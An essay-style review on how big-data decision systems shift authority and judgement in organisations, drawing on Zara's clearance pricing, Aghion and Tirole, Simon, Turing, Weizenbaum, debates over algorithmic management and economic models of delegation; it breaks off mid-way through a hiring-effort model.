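# Human Judgement in Organisational Decisions Automated by Big-Data Systems

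## What a decision consists of and how a system can take it over

Large organisations increasingly use big-data systems to make or prepare decisions that employees used to make, such as what price to charge, which job applicants to interview, who works which shift, and which insurance claims look fraudulent. These systems turn large, continuously collected records into scores, forecasts, recommendations or decisions. Economists, psychologists, lawyers and sociologists of work have studied what happens to the people who previously made these decisions. They repeatedly ask where authority goes when a system takes over part of a decision, and which safeguards, if any, keep a person's judgement effective once the system is running.

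Most decisions in organisations have several steps, and software can take over one of them without changing the rest. Both questions are therefore hard to answer if we treat a decision as a single act that belongs either to a person or to a machine. A simple example is a clothing chain's weekly discount on a winter coat, which has a well-documented real counterpart in the clearance sales of the Spanish retailer Zara.

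### The steps behind a discount

Suppose it is January, the chain has 400 coats left, and the sale has six weeks to run. Somebody first has to find out how many coats each shop has and how fast they have been selling. Somebody then has to forecast how many would sell at €79.99 and how many at €59.99. The chain wants revenue, but it also wants to clear the rails for the spring collection, so somebody has to weigh those aims and choose a price. Shop staff then find the coats and relabel them. Finally, somebody has to answer for the result when the finance director asks why so many coats went to a wholesaler in March.

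Until 2007 people did nearly all of this at Zara. Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, describe a committee of four or five executives who reviewed the unsold stock with the two sales managers for Spain and agreed the opening markdowns there. Standard conversion tables turned the Spanish prices into prices for every other country, and the country managers could then argue for changes. Once the sale had begun, each country manager and someone from the committee revised the prices, typically every week. With little time and no written guidelines, they worked out how long the remaining stock would last at the average sales rate of the last three days, and cut the price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale.

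The system that Caro and Gallien built with Zara's pricing team had a module that collected data, a model that predicted demand and a model that found the best prices from those predictions. It covered the first two steps of the decision and proposed an answer to the fourth. Shop staff still had to change the labels. The country manager still had to answer for the prices and could reject the system's proposals (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023, *Believing in Analytics*), so the change would not have been visible from who was formally responsible for the decision.

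### Prediction, judgement and what the data leave out

Prediction means filling in missing information from data, such as the number of coats that would sell at a price nobody has tried yet. This was particularly hard for Zara, which almost never discounts during the season and so begins each clearance sale with almost no record of how buyers respond to lower prices. Caro and Gallien's model estimated the response from articles with similar features in earlier seasons, then updated the estimate as the first clearance sales data came in.

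Even a perfect forecast may not settle the price. Suppose, using invented figures, that 320 of the 400 coats would sell at €79.99 and all 400 at €59.99. The higher price brings in about €25,600 and leaves 80 coats unsold, while the lower price brings in about €24,000 and leaves none. The difference is €1,600, or €20 for each unsold coat. The lower price is better if clearing a coat is worth more than €20 to the chain; otherwise the higher price is better. Sales records do not show what clearing a coat is worth, so somebody has to judge it. Judgement means deciding what matters in a case and how much, including reasons the data do not contain.

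An organisation can write the €20 into the software, but somebody still has to make that judgement. They make it once, in advance, for every coat in every shop, instead of week by week for each coat.

Something like this conflict of aims arose at Zara. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that stock levels and speed of sale were more salient to the managers than revenue, which was the company's goal and what the system maximised. They treat this as a bias, and their finding that the managers' incentives did not conflict with the system's aim supports that reading in this case. In a company with less settled aims, it would be much harder to tell a biased manager from one who has a different, and possibly better, idea of what the sale is for.

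Managers may also have private information, meaning facts that they know from being on the spot but that the system's data lacks, such as a closing-down sale that began this morning at the shop across the street. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* gives the possibility of such information as the reason why most firms still let managers reject the output of data-driven tools. The information may be public knowledge outside the database, as news of the pandemic was in the spring of 2020. Marabelli, Newell and Handunge (2021), in *The lifecycle of algorithmic decision-making systems*, recall that large distributors such as Amazon ran out of toilet paper and face masks that spring after a jump in demand that their automatic systems had not predicted.

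A manager can use what she knows only if she has discretion, the freedom to decide a case differently from the rule or the system. Zara limited discretion well before it introduced the software. A clearance price could go down but never up again, and all articles in a product group that had shared a regular price had to change price together, so no country manager could have marked down our one coat by itself. A person with discretion may use it for an override, which replaces the system's output with a different decision. An override may reflect private information or, just as easily, an old habit, and nobody can tell which from a log that lists only the two prices.

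### Signing and deciding

The country manager who approves a list of prices has the recognised right to set them, but she may not really control what they are. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, terms that are standard in economics. In their account, real authority follows from information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she will rubber-stamp it for fear of picking something worse.

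Their model puts this in simple terms. The superior learns what the options are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the option she likes best. If she is not and he is, his proposal goes through. His proposal therefore settles the matter with probability

(1 − E) × e.

If a pricing system takes the subordinate's place, e is 1, because the system always has a price to propose. If the manager has time to examine one price in ten properly, E is 0.1, and the system's proposals determine the other 90% of prices, even though she signs off on all of them.

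How much she loses by this depends on how far the aims behind the proposals overlap with her own. Aghion and Tirole measure the overlap with a number α, above 0 and at most 1. If her own best choice would earn 100, an unexamined proposal earns 100α on average. At α = 0.95, rubber-stamping is sensible because investigating a price takes effort. At α = 0.4, she gives up a lot, and she may not find out because that would take the information she lacks.

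Aghion and Tirole expect overload and urgency, among other conditions, to move real authority to subordinates. Both conditions apply to a manager who has several hundred prices to approve by the evening.

The comparison with software is imperfect because the subordinate in the model is a person with interests of his own, who puts in more effort when he expects to get his way. Software has no interests, and the aim behind its proposals comes from the people who specified it. The manager's real authority therefore passes to whoever chose the target, the data and the limits, rather than to the machine. Those choices were perhaps made months earlier and not for any particular coat.

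The rate at which managers accept a system's proposals also doesn't show how much real authority they have. A manager who studies every price and agrees with 95% of them has the same acceptance rate as one who studies none and rejects 5% at random. Establishing who decides requires further evidence, such as whether the manager notices when the system is wrong.

### From advice to acting alone

A system can take over a decision to varying degrees. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions that a machine might perform (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and observe that each can be automated to a different extent. A retail chain might fully automate its sales records and forecasts but barely automate its choice of prices.

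For the choice itself the paper draws on an older scale of ten levels. Five are enough for the coat:

1. The system gives no help. The manager reads the sales report and sets a price.
2. The system advises. It displays several prices or a single suggestion, and the manager enters whatever price she likes.
3. The system acts if approved. It prepares the change to €79.99, and the new price goes to the shops when she confirms it.
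4. The system acts unless stopped. The new price goes out at six o'clock if she has not blocked it by then.
5. The system acts alone. The price goes out, and she may or may not hear about it afterwards.

Moving from the third level to the fourth reverses the effect of doing nothing, though the visible change is only which button the screen offers. If the manager is ill on Monday, the coat keeps its old price at the third level and gets a new one at the fourth.

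At the second and third levels, the software is a recommendation system, which proposes a decision that a person may accept or reject. At the fifth, it produces automated decisions, which take effect without a person considering the individual case. The fourth level can be either, depending on whether anyone opened the list before six o'clock, and a company may not know whether anyone did. Data protection law has its own tests for when a decision counts as solely automated. Many real arrangements are mixed. At the online retailer Zalando, for example, algorithms set most prices but people can override them, according to *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*.

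In human review, a person examines the output in a single case, before or after the decision takes effect. Human oversight is broader and covers every arrangement by which people monitor, correct or stop a system, including an alarm that goes off when a price falls below cost. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention two failures that even a crude alarm might have caught. In one, software that set prices by tracking competitors priced a textbook at $23 million. In the other, such software priced thousands of products at a penny, causing losses of up to £100,000 for many small sellers.

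### Why organisations automate

In *Automation*, Sheridan more or less explains why people go beyond the second level despite failures like these. He defines automation as whatever computers and machines can do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people could do it directly.

Accuracy is the best-supported gain in clothing retail. Caro and Gallien tested their pricing process in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores during the clearance sale for the 2008 autumn and winter season. Controlling for outside factors, they estimated that it raised clearance revenue by about 6%. Zara's clearance sales brought in more than a billion euros that year, so the same gain across the company would have been worth some €60 million. The test covered only one season in two fairly small markets, and Caro and Gallien were evaluating a system they had designed. Still, it isn't surprising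 that a forecasting model did better than the old process, which was a rule of thumb that people applied in a hurry.

Automating a decision can also make it more consistent. *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, a study of pricing in sales between businesses, points out that people's decisions can drift with time and circumstance, whereas an algorithm applies the same pricing rule at any hour. A salesperson may, for example, try to recover the morning's losses in the afternoon. The study still favours combining salespeople with the algorithm, because salespeople pick up contextual cues that nobody can code. Consistency also helps only if the rule is good, since a system with a bad rule can misprice the coats in every country on the same evening, where a manager would misprice them in only one.

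### Whose authority can shift

The manager's lost authority has to go somewhere, and front-line workers, line managers and head office might each gain or lose some. The front-line worker is the shop assistant who hears customers say that the coat is too thin. She never had formal authority over the price, but she could informally influence someone who did, and that influence is worth less if her manager merely confirms a list. The line manager, here the country manager, has the most obvious stake. Head office may gain a good deal, because a setting in the software applies at once to every country that uses it, whereas under Zara's old process its committee had to discuss changes country by country.

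Some of the data team's choices look technical but also involve judgement. If a coat sold out in its second week, the records show how many the shops sold, not how many customers wanted one. Somebody has to decide how to estimate the unmet demand, and that estimate is used to set the next price. Zara developed its system internally, but many firms buy theirs from a supplier that has already made some of these choices and may know little about the client. Marabelli and colleagues discuss two choices that arise at the design stage: whether to build a model that people can inspect or an opaque one that may predict better, and how much testing to do before release. They argue that data scientists should work in constant contact with people from other fields, partly because design flaws cause problems later, when the system is in use.

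Automation can also reduce the influence of the person whom the decision concerns. A customer who dislikes the price of a coat can walk out, which gives her effective power over a clothing chain. A rejected job applicant or benefit claimant has no such option, but before automation she may have been able to talk to an official who had some discretion and could consider a fact missing from the form. If the official can now only read out the system's result, the claimant has also lost some influence over the decision, even though it never appeared on an organisation chart.

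## Computing theory and the idea of management as a procedure

The idea of splitting a decision into steps and giving some of them to a machine is older than the electronic computer. In the 1790s the French government put the engineer Gaspard de Prony in charge of producing new mathematical tables to go with its recently adopted decimal measures. The tables were to include the logarithms of every number from 1 to 200,000. De Prony worked out that he would not live to finish them, even with three or four able colleagues.

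De Prony stopped at a bookshop, opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on how pin makers divide their work, and decided to manufacture logarithms like pins, according to an account that the English mathematician Charles Babbage reprinted in 1832. Simon and Newell (1958) retold the story in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a speech to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan military and business operations. In the text reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, they conclude, half in jest, that Adam Smith was the real inventor of the digital computer. Herbert Simon, who gave the speech, studied organisations and thought that people could also divide up much of a manager's work and hand it to machines.

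### De Prony's clerks

De Prony set up three groups. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew a good deal of mathematics turned the formulas into starting numbers, and sixty to eighty clerks did the rest by adding and subtracting. According to Whittaker's *Origin Stories*, many of the clerks were hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers in the Revolution.

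A table of squares shows how clerks with so little mathematics could do the work. The first four squares are 1, 4, 9 and 16. The gaps between them are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. A clerk who has the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can therefore extend the table indefinitely. He adds 1 and 3 to get 4, then 3 and 2 to get the next gap, 5, then 4 and 5 to get 9. He doesn't need to know what a square is. Logarithms need more columns of gaps and the results are approximate, but the clerk's task is the same.

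Nine-tenths of the clerks knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and Babbage reports that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. He does not say why, but perhaps people who know only the procedure have less reason to depart from it.

De Prony also had two workshops do the same calculations separately, so that each checked the other, and the middle group could verify the clerks' results without redoing them. These checks rely on every entry in the table having one right answer. If two teams both price our winter coat at €59.99, we learn only that they followed the same rule, and that rule may still use the wrong value for clearing the coat from stock.

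Babbage favoured the division of labour partly because it saved wages. Pin workers in his day earned from 4½ pence to 6 shillings a day, and he calculated that pins would cost three and three-quarter times as much if the best-paid workman did every step. By the same reasoning, a mathematician should not be paid to do addition that a lower-paid clerk can do. Babbage designed one calculating engine to replace the sixty to eighty clerks and later a more general one, the Analytical Engine, but completed neither. Simon and Newell credit him with the conditional transfer, an instruction that makes the machine's next step depend on the result so far. Almost any business procedure needs something similar, for example to treat an overdue invoice differently from one that isn't due yet.

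### Turing's clerk

A century later, Alan Turing showed in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) that no general procedure can determine whether a mathematical statement follows from given axioms. To prove this, he needed an exact definition of a procedure, which he based on what a person does when calculating a number by hand.

Turing compares a person doing a calculation on paper to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, because human memory is limited. A tape divided into squares replaces the paper, and the machine reads one square at a time. The symbol on that square and the machine's present condition together determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition. One of Turing's examples prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each digit. It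 needs four conditions. In the first it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it moves right again, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right again and returns to the first.

Zeldes (2013), in *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers*, points out that the tape is the squared paper on which a child does sums, reduced to a single line. Zeldes also quotes Turing's statement, which matters a good deal for organisations, that the state of the calculation depends entirely on the symbols on the tape and a "note of instructions". Turing imagines a clerk who may stop work at any point and leave a note, so that somebody else can carry on with only the note and the paper.

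Managers of large offices try to arrange their work in much the same way, so that a case doesn't stall when someone falls ill. The drawback is that what a clerk knows about a customer can't affect the result unless it appears in the file or the rules.

Turing also showed that a single machine can do the work of any other if somebody writes a description of the other machine on its tape. A company with a modern computer can therefore change a procedure by rewriting a program, without buying new equipment. Turing mentions but does not pursue "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. A recommendation system that waits for a manager's approval is loosely similar, although the manager should have reasons for her choice.

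Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every possible machine, whether it will go on producing digits or get stuck. A retailer can still test its own pricing software for this fault, but it can't buy a program that would detect the fault in all programs.

None of this says how much of a manager's work is calculation. Simon thought that a great deal of it was.

### Simon and the premises of a decision

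Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, began by studying public administration. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he treats a decision as a choice between alternatives. *Making Choices Rational*, a critical account of his ideas, explains that an ideal decision-maker would list every alternative, work out all the consequences of each and compare them. Simon objected that nobody can do this, because people lack the information and the capacity to process it, a condition he called bounded rationality. They therefore satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. A country manager at Zara who cut a price because the stock looked likely to outlast the sale was satisficing, since she hadn't compared every price she might have charged.

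In Simon's view, organisations make this easier by settling much of a decision in advance. He called whatever a decision-maker takes as given the premises of the decision. These can be factual, such as a sales forecast, or concern values, such as an instruction from head office to prioritise revenue over clearing the rails. Training, norms and the chain of command all supply premises. Simon thought a scientific description of an organisation should set out which decisions each person makes and what influences those decisions.

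Simon's account of premises is useful for thinking about big-data systems, because a forecast supplied by software is a premise for a manager's decision. If a manager gets her forecast, options and target from the same system, she has little left to decide, even if she may enter any price she likes. Aghion and Tirole also tie real authority to information, but Simon's account covers values as well. Someone who can change a manager's target can change her decisions without giving her an order about them.

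Simon's best-known term for routine choices, "programmed decisions", comes from *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). People make these decisions by a definite procedure because they recur. His examples include reordering office supplies and working out the pay of an employee who has been ill. Non-programmed decisions are new, unstructured or unusually important, such as whether to open shops in a country where the firm has never traded. Simon saw the two types as ends of a range. Programmed decisions don't require a computer, since a clerk can make them by following a rule book.

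Other theorists doubt that organisations decide this way at all, and *Making Choices Rational* contrasts several of them with Simon. James March thought that people often ask what someone in their position should do in such a situation, instead of comparing consequences. With Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen, he also proposed the "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and people drift around an organisation and become attached to one another when there is a decision to make. Robert Burgelman described how Intel's strategy changed long before its management formally decided to change it.

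If these accounts are right, a system that computes the best means to a given end automates something that organisations only sometimes do. This needn't count against the system, since a firm that sets its prices through a garbage-can process might welcome a formula.

### Heuristic search and Simon's forecasts

Early in 1956 Simon told his students that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. They had simulated on paper a program, the Logic Theorist, that would prove theorems in logic. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of artificial intelligence, the program treated reasoning as a search through a tree whose branches are sequences of possible steps.

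Such trees quickly become too large to search in full. If there are ten possible steps at each point, there are a million sequences of six steps. A program that follows only the two most promising steps each time has 64 to examine. It needs rules of thumb, or heuristics, to pick those two, and it may miss the branch that contains the proof. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes how Newell became fascinated by heuristics as a student of the mathematician George Polya, who tried to teach problem solving as a method.

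The Logic Theorist mattered for management because Simon thought that managers, like the program, relied on heuristics. If a machine could use heuristics, automation might extend to non-programmed decisions. In *Post-Industrial Engineering*, Mamo (2011) argues that artificial intelligence grew out of studies of mental work, in an attempt to automate routine decisions in large organisations.

Newell and Simon intended their next program, the General Problem Solver, for problems of any kind, once somebody had specified a starting position, a goal and the permitted moves. A textbook exercise in logic includes all of these. Managers may start with only an observation such as "sales are disappointing", and turning that into a problem a program can solve may be most of the job. The *Communications of the ACM* column reports that Newell and Simon's techniques worked startlingly well on textbook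 theorems but gave disappointing results in other situations.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes four forecasts that Simon made in the 1957 speech for the next ten years. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics judged to have considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

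Critics disagree about whether the music forecast came true, and the others missed their date. The chess forecast took forty years instead of ten to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue's method did not fit Simon's theory very well either. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts Simon's chess programs, which searched selectively as a person might, with more powerful ones that used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge.

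Simon made bolder forecasts about management. In 1960 he wrote that within much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of taking over any human function in an organisation. He did not expect firms to automate everything, because their use of machines would depend on cost. He pictured a future company with physical production at the bottom, largely automated programmed decisions in the middle, and people at the top working with machines to monitor and redesign the layers below.

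Simon was closest to right about the middle layer, as computers did take over much of the work in payroll, stock control and order processing. But in 2007, more than twenty years after his forecast period ended, Zara's managers were still setting clearance prices by rule of thumb, although markdowns recur every week of every sale and seem about as programmable as a decision can be. His forecast of general technical capability was plainly wrong for 1985. He seems to have overestimated both how much heuristic search could do and how quickly firms would write down procedures they had never had to state.

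### Operations research and Beer's cybernetics

Others besides Simon were trying to turn management into a science. Operations research began with British and American military problems in the Second World War, and its practitioners then moved into industry. A typical method is linear programming, which finds the quantities that give the highest profit or lowest cost within stated limits, for example on machine hours and materials. The part of Zara's system that used the forecasts to find the best prices belongs to the same tradition. The mathematics is usually sound, but the user has to supply the objective and the limits, and the output may not reveal that the objective was wrong.

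The British operations researcher Stafford Beer took from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, the principle that a controller needs responses at least as varied as the disturbances it has to deal with. Since no head office can match the variety of events in every factory, Beer concluded that factories must handle most events themselves.

Beer had a chance to build something like this in Chile, where he worked on Project Cybersyn for Salvador Allende's government from 1971. Nationalised factories were to send production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. Under Beer's design, a warning went first to the factory and reached the next level up only if the factory had not solved the problem within a set time. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out how well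 this worked in ordinary conditions. The design is still interesting because it specified when higher levels should not intervene, whereas Simon's organisation runs mostly on premises set from above.

### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that some of this work would be wrong even if it succeeded. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was alarmed by how seriously they took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, a calculation that a machine can be programmed to do, from choosing, which requires judgement based on what someone has lived through and cares about.

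Weizenbaum argued that it would be wrong to give a computer a judge's task, whatever it knew or could do. He therefore thought that his colleague John McCarthy had missed the point by asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. He also worried about large programs that many people had written and patched over the years until nobody understood them. An organisation that relies on such a program can't explain its decisions, and its staff may come to feel that they are not responsible for those decisions.

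In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is the skilled processing of representations, such as the record of a loan applicant. Judgement also requires a commitment to the world that the record is about. A person with judgement knows that the record is not the applicant, and cares if the two differ. Smith argued that the systems of his day had no judgement, though he did not rule it out for future machines. He feared that people would use existing systems for tasks that need it.

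Both men take judgement to involve both weighing one aim against another and feeling responsible for the answer. The second part makes their claims harder to test. A researcher can check whether a loan officer spots a wrong record, but it is less clear how to check whether she is committed to the world.

Simon's best reply was that judgement is less mysterious than it feels. A chess master who sees a good move at a glance is recognising one of tens of thousands of patterns stored from earlier games. Simon thought an experienced manager's intuition worked the same way. If so, intuition differs from calculation in being faster and harder to put into words, and a machine with enough patterns could in principle do the same. His side can also cite studies comparing the predictions of formulas and experts, in which the formulas usually do at least as well.

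This seems a good answer for prediction and for diagnosing familiar problems. It is weaker for values, as Simon's own theory implies, since he argued in 1947 that no set of facts can establish what an organisation ought to aim for. It is still disputed whether somebody can settle such values beforehand and leave the rest to calculation. This seems possible for ordinary coats. Weizenbaum and Smith have a stronger argument about cases that the people who set the values did not foresee, because someone then has to notice that the stated values don't fit.

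Two scholars at Kozminski University in Warsaw returned to this question in 2026, and both used Simon's work to support their positions. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak argues that artificial intelligence often makes organisations' decisions less rational even as it makes their predictions more accurate. He takes from Simon the view that bounded rationality is the normal condition of organisations, not a defect for technology to repair. He sees a rational organisation as one that can question its own aims and categories.

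Jemielniak argues that software weakens this ability in four ways. First, organisations have to give the software a measurable stand-in for their real goal. Second, staff show automation bias, following a system's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. Third, the software sorts cases into categories and drops the details that don't fit, as when an American welfare system required a fixed address from homeless applicants. Fourth, precise scores discourage people from asking whether the target makes sense.

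His clearest example of a bad stand-in is a healthcare program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Its users wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, and it measured need by healthcare costs. Because the health system had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated black patients' need for care.

Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, replies that Jemielniak compares real software with idealised people. She argues that human organisations are also bad at questioning their premises, citing Diane Vaughan's study of how routine and culture kept people from recognising what was going wrong before the *Challenger* disaster. Jemielniak uses the garbage can model to show how much interpretation organisations need, but the organisations it describes can also make bad decisions for political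 reasons. She adds that he uses only half of Simon's work, leaving out the decades Simon spent on programs meant to extend human reasoning. She sees the healthcare program as a reason to choose a better measure of need and to audit such programs more strictly.

Przegalinska is right that a list of failures can't establish a general claim about software unless we also know how often the software succeeds and how often people fail at the same task. But her remedy requires somebody to notice that cost is a poor measure of need, and Jemielniak's complaint is that people stop noticing such things.

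In this case researchers did notice, by comparing the program's scores with patients' health records. They could hardly have done that with the unrecorded impressions of thousands of doctors, which supports Przegalinska's further point that formal systems can make an organisation's habits easier to inspect. Neither author offers new data. As Przegalinska says, whether organisations question their aims less once they have such software is an empirical question, and she describes the evidence so far as mixed.

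### From written rules to learned ones

The programs that Weizenbaum criticised in 1976 followed rules that people had written. So did the expert systems of the following decade, whose builders interviewed specialists and tried to put their knowledge into explicit rules. For example, an insurer's rule might send a claim to an investigator if the policy is less than 60 days old and the loss exceeds €5,000. Specialists often found it hard to state what they knew, and the rules became difficult to maintain as exceptions accumulated.

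Most big-data systems get their rules from past records instead. The insurer collects, say, 100,000 old claims, each marked with whether it turned out to be fraudulent. A learning procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions fit those records as well as possible, so nobody has to explain how to recognise fraud. The *Communications of the ACM* column calls the present reliance on networks trained on large data sets a profound break with earlier artificial intelligence.

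The break also changes who supplies the premises. The specialist who used to write the 60-day rule now has less influence, while the people who choose the records and the target have more. The investigators of ten years ago also have more influence, because the old files can show only the fraud that somebody detected. If those investigators mostly looked at claims from certain districts, the model may learn to do the same, although nobody decided that it should.

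Checking the system also becomes a different job. A claims manager can read the 60-day rule, think of a customer whom it would treat unfairly and ask for an exception. She can't do this with a model made of a million numbers, so she has to test it on cases and look at the results. In a 1950 paper, Turing proposed building machines that learn and remarked that their teachers would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them. Written rules can become unreadable too, as Weizenbaum's patched programs did after years of neglect, but a large trained model is hard to read from the start.

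Learned rules also stretch Simon's idea of a programmed decision. The computer still follows a definite procedure, in Turing's sense, but no person worked that procedure out, and retraining on new data may change thousands of outcomes without anyone amending a rule. Learned rules let organisations automate decisions for which nobody could write adequate instructions, such as judging whether a photograph of a damaged car matches the claim. Simon expected machines to take on such decisions, but by reasoning with heuristics that people would recognise.

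### Taylor's successor, or something else?

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American mechanical engineer, applied fixed procedures to manual work long before Turing defined what a fixed procedure is. Under his scientific management, engineers observed and timed workers, collected the results in a planning department and told each worker the "one best way" to do the job. Taylor said that in future the system, not the man, would have to come first.

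Algorithmic management means using software to direct, evaluate or discipline workers in place of a human manager. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 in a study of ride-hailing drivers, and many writers have since treated the practice as Taylor's method with better instruments. Stark and Vanden Broeck, in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, list some of their names for it, including "digital Taylorism" and "Taylorism on steroids". Like Taylor's planning department, the software can decide how many seconds a task should take, and in both cases the worker can no longer choose how to do the job.

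The idea of management as a procedure may predate Taylor. Whittaker traces it to Babbage, who advised factory owners on what data to collect about their workers, and from Babbage to the slave plantations of the British West Indies. The historian Thomas Holt found that planters tried to impose central surveillance, division of labour, a controlled pace of work and written rules, much as factory owners did. Whittaker also cites Caitlin Rosenthal's history of plantation accounting as evidence that guides to plantation management circulated among British capitalists. She warns against equating factory work with slavery, which rested on terror and on treating black people as commodities.

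This is good evidence that factory discipline did not simply come with the machines. The evidence for a link to Babbage himself is weaker. Whittaker acknowledges that he wrote little about slavery, and says that he restated plantation methods "knowingly or not". Some features of his engines could also have explanations other than hers. For instance, she regards their printed output as a means of watching the workman who operated them, but printing also avoided the copying errors that spoilt hand-made tables.

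Stark and Vanden Broeck reject the comparison with Taylor for a different reason. They think an online platform is a new kind of organisation that does not work like a factory. Taylor's engineers wanted to supervise labour inside a firm, through a chain of command in which supervisors were themselves supervised. A platform has to manage people who mostly do not work for it, including sellers, customers and advertisers, and it does so by getting them to act on one another. An eBay buyer has no authority from eBay and takes no orders from it, yet her rating of a seller helps to determine how the seller fares. They add that the new managers treat machines as capable of learning, whereas Taylor treated people as programmable machines.

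Stark and Vanden Broeck concede, however, that Amazon uses scientific management in its distribution centres and algorithmic management on its platform. Even they would therefore accept the comparison with Taylor for a warehouse worker whose software sets her pace. Much of the disagreement is about what the term "algorithmic management" should cover. If it covers only the direction of workers, continuity with Taylor is the better description of many workplaces. Stark and Vanden Broeck's account fits platforms better, and it identifies a problem that factory workers did not have. A factory worker knew which foreman had marked him down, but a seller who drops in eBay's rankings may find that the buyers only gave ratings, the software only added them up, and the company denies having judged her.

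## Economic models of whether the person or the system should decide

Simon thought cost would determine how much of a manager's work firms gave to machines. Economists have since built models in which a cheap and fairly accurate system can still leave a firm worse off, because people may work less hard once they have it. The models are too simple to determine what a firm should do with a particular system, but they show which facts the decision depends on.

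### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, consider a person who must choose between a safe action and a risky one. Without a prediction, she chooses the safe action. If a machine predicts good conditions, she takes the risk. Her own judgement may also reveal something the machine can't predict, either a hidden opportunity that makes the risky action better than it looks or a hidden cost that makes it worse.

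Suppose a buyer for a clothing chain can reorder last year's coat for a certain profit of 50 or order a new style, which earns 100 if it catches on and loses 20 if it doesn't (the figures are invented). At even odds the new style earns 40 on average, so she reorders the old coat. If she realises that the new style would also attract younger customers, worth another 60, its average profit rises to 100 and she orders it. Her insight earns the chain an extra 50 on average. If she realises instead that the new style would take 60 from jacket sales, nothing changes, because she wasn't going to order it anyway.

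A perfect forecast reverses this. When the forecast is good, she orders the new style whether or not she has thought about younger customers. When it is bad, the extra 60 only brings the new style up to 40, so she still prefers the old coat. Spotting the opportunity is therefore worth nothing. Spotting the lost jacket sales is worth 10 whenever the forecast is good, because the new style would then earn 40 and the old coat 50.

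Better prediction therefore replaces judgement that finds reasons to take a risk, and raises the value of judgement that finds reasons not to. Agrawal and colleagues apply this to radiology, where the safe action is an invasive procedure to identify a mass and the risky one is to wait. Better scans let doctors wait more often, so it becomes more useful to notice when waiting would be a mistake. When hidden costs are large, a firm whose staff are good at finding them should prefer a machine that gives answers more often, even though it is also wrong more often.

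They also consider a person who oversees many kinds of decision and judges each less well as she takes on more. She does best to leave decisions with small hidden effects to the machine, even though her input would improve some of them. This is a reasonable argument for letting some decisions through without review, but it requires somebody to know beforehand which decisions have small hidden effects.

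### The hiring manager's effort

In Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, the person also chooses how hard to work. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model by replacing the superior's own investigations with a system's. One of their examples is a system that filters job applicants, so we can imagine a firm with one vacancy, a hiring manager and several candidates who all look alike until someone investigates them. Four quantities matter:

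- E is the chance that the system finds the best candidate for the firm. Using it costs nothing extra.
- e is the manager's effort, which is also the chance that he finds out which candidate he likes best. It costs him g(e), and each further bit of effort costs more than the last.
- α is again the overlap in aims. The firm gets B from its own best candidate and αB from the manager's favourite.
- β measures how much the manager likes the firm's best candidate. He gets b from his own favourite and βb from the firm's.

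Like α, β is above 0 and at most 1. Leaving the post empty is worth 0, and some candidates are so bad that the firm and the manager would each prefer an empty post to picking blindly.

If the system has authority, its choice stands whenever it finds one, and the manager's choice counts only when it doesn't:

Firm: EB + (1 − E)eαB

Manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

If the manager has authority, he hires his favourite when he has found one and otherwise accepts the system's candidate:

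Firm: eαB + (1 − e)EB

Manager: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

The manager works harder until a little more effort would cost him as much as it brings in. If g′(e) is the cost of that little more, he stops where

g′(e) = (1 − E)b when the system decides, and

g′(e) = (1 − βE)b when he decides.

When the system decides, his search is wasted whenever the system finds a candidate, so it benefits him only with probability 1 − E. When he decides, his search always counts, but he gains less than b from it because he could have expected Eβb by waiting for the system. Since β is at most 1, he works at least as hard with authority as without it. In both cases he works less as E rises. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* gives everyday equivalents, such as drivers who get lazy about checking their mirrors. Researchers have also tested the prediction in an experiment with recruiters.

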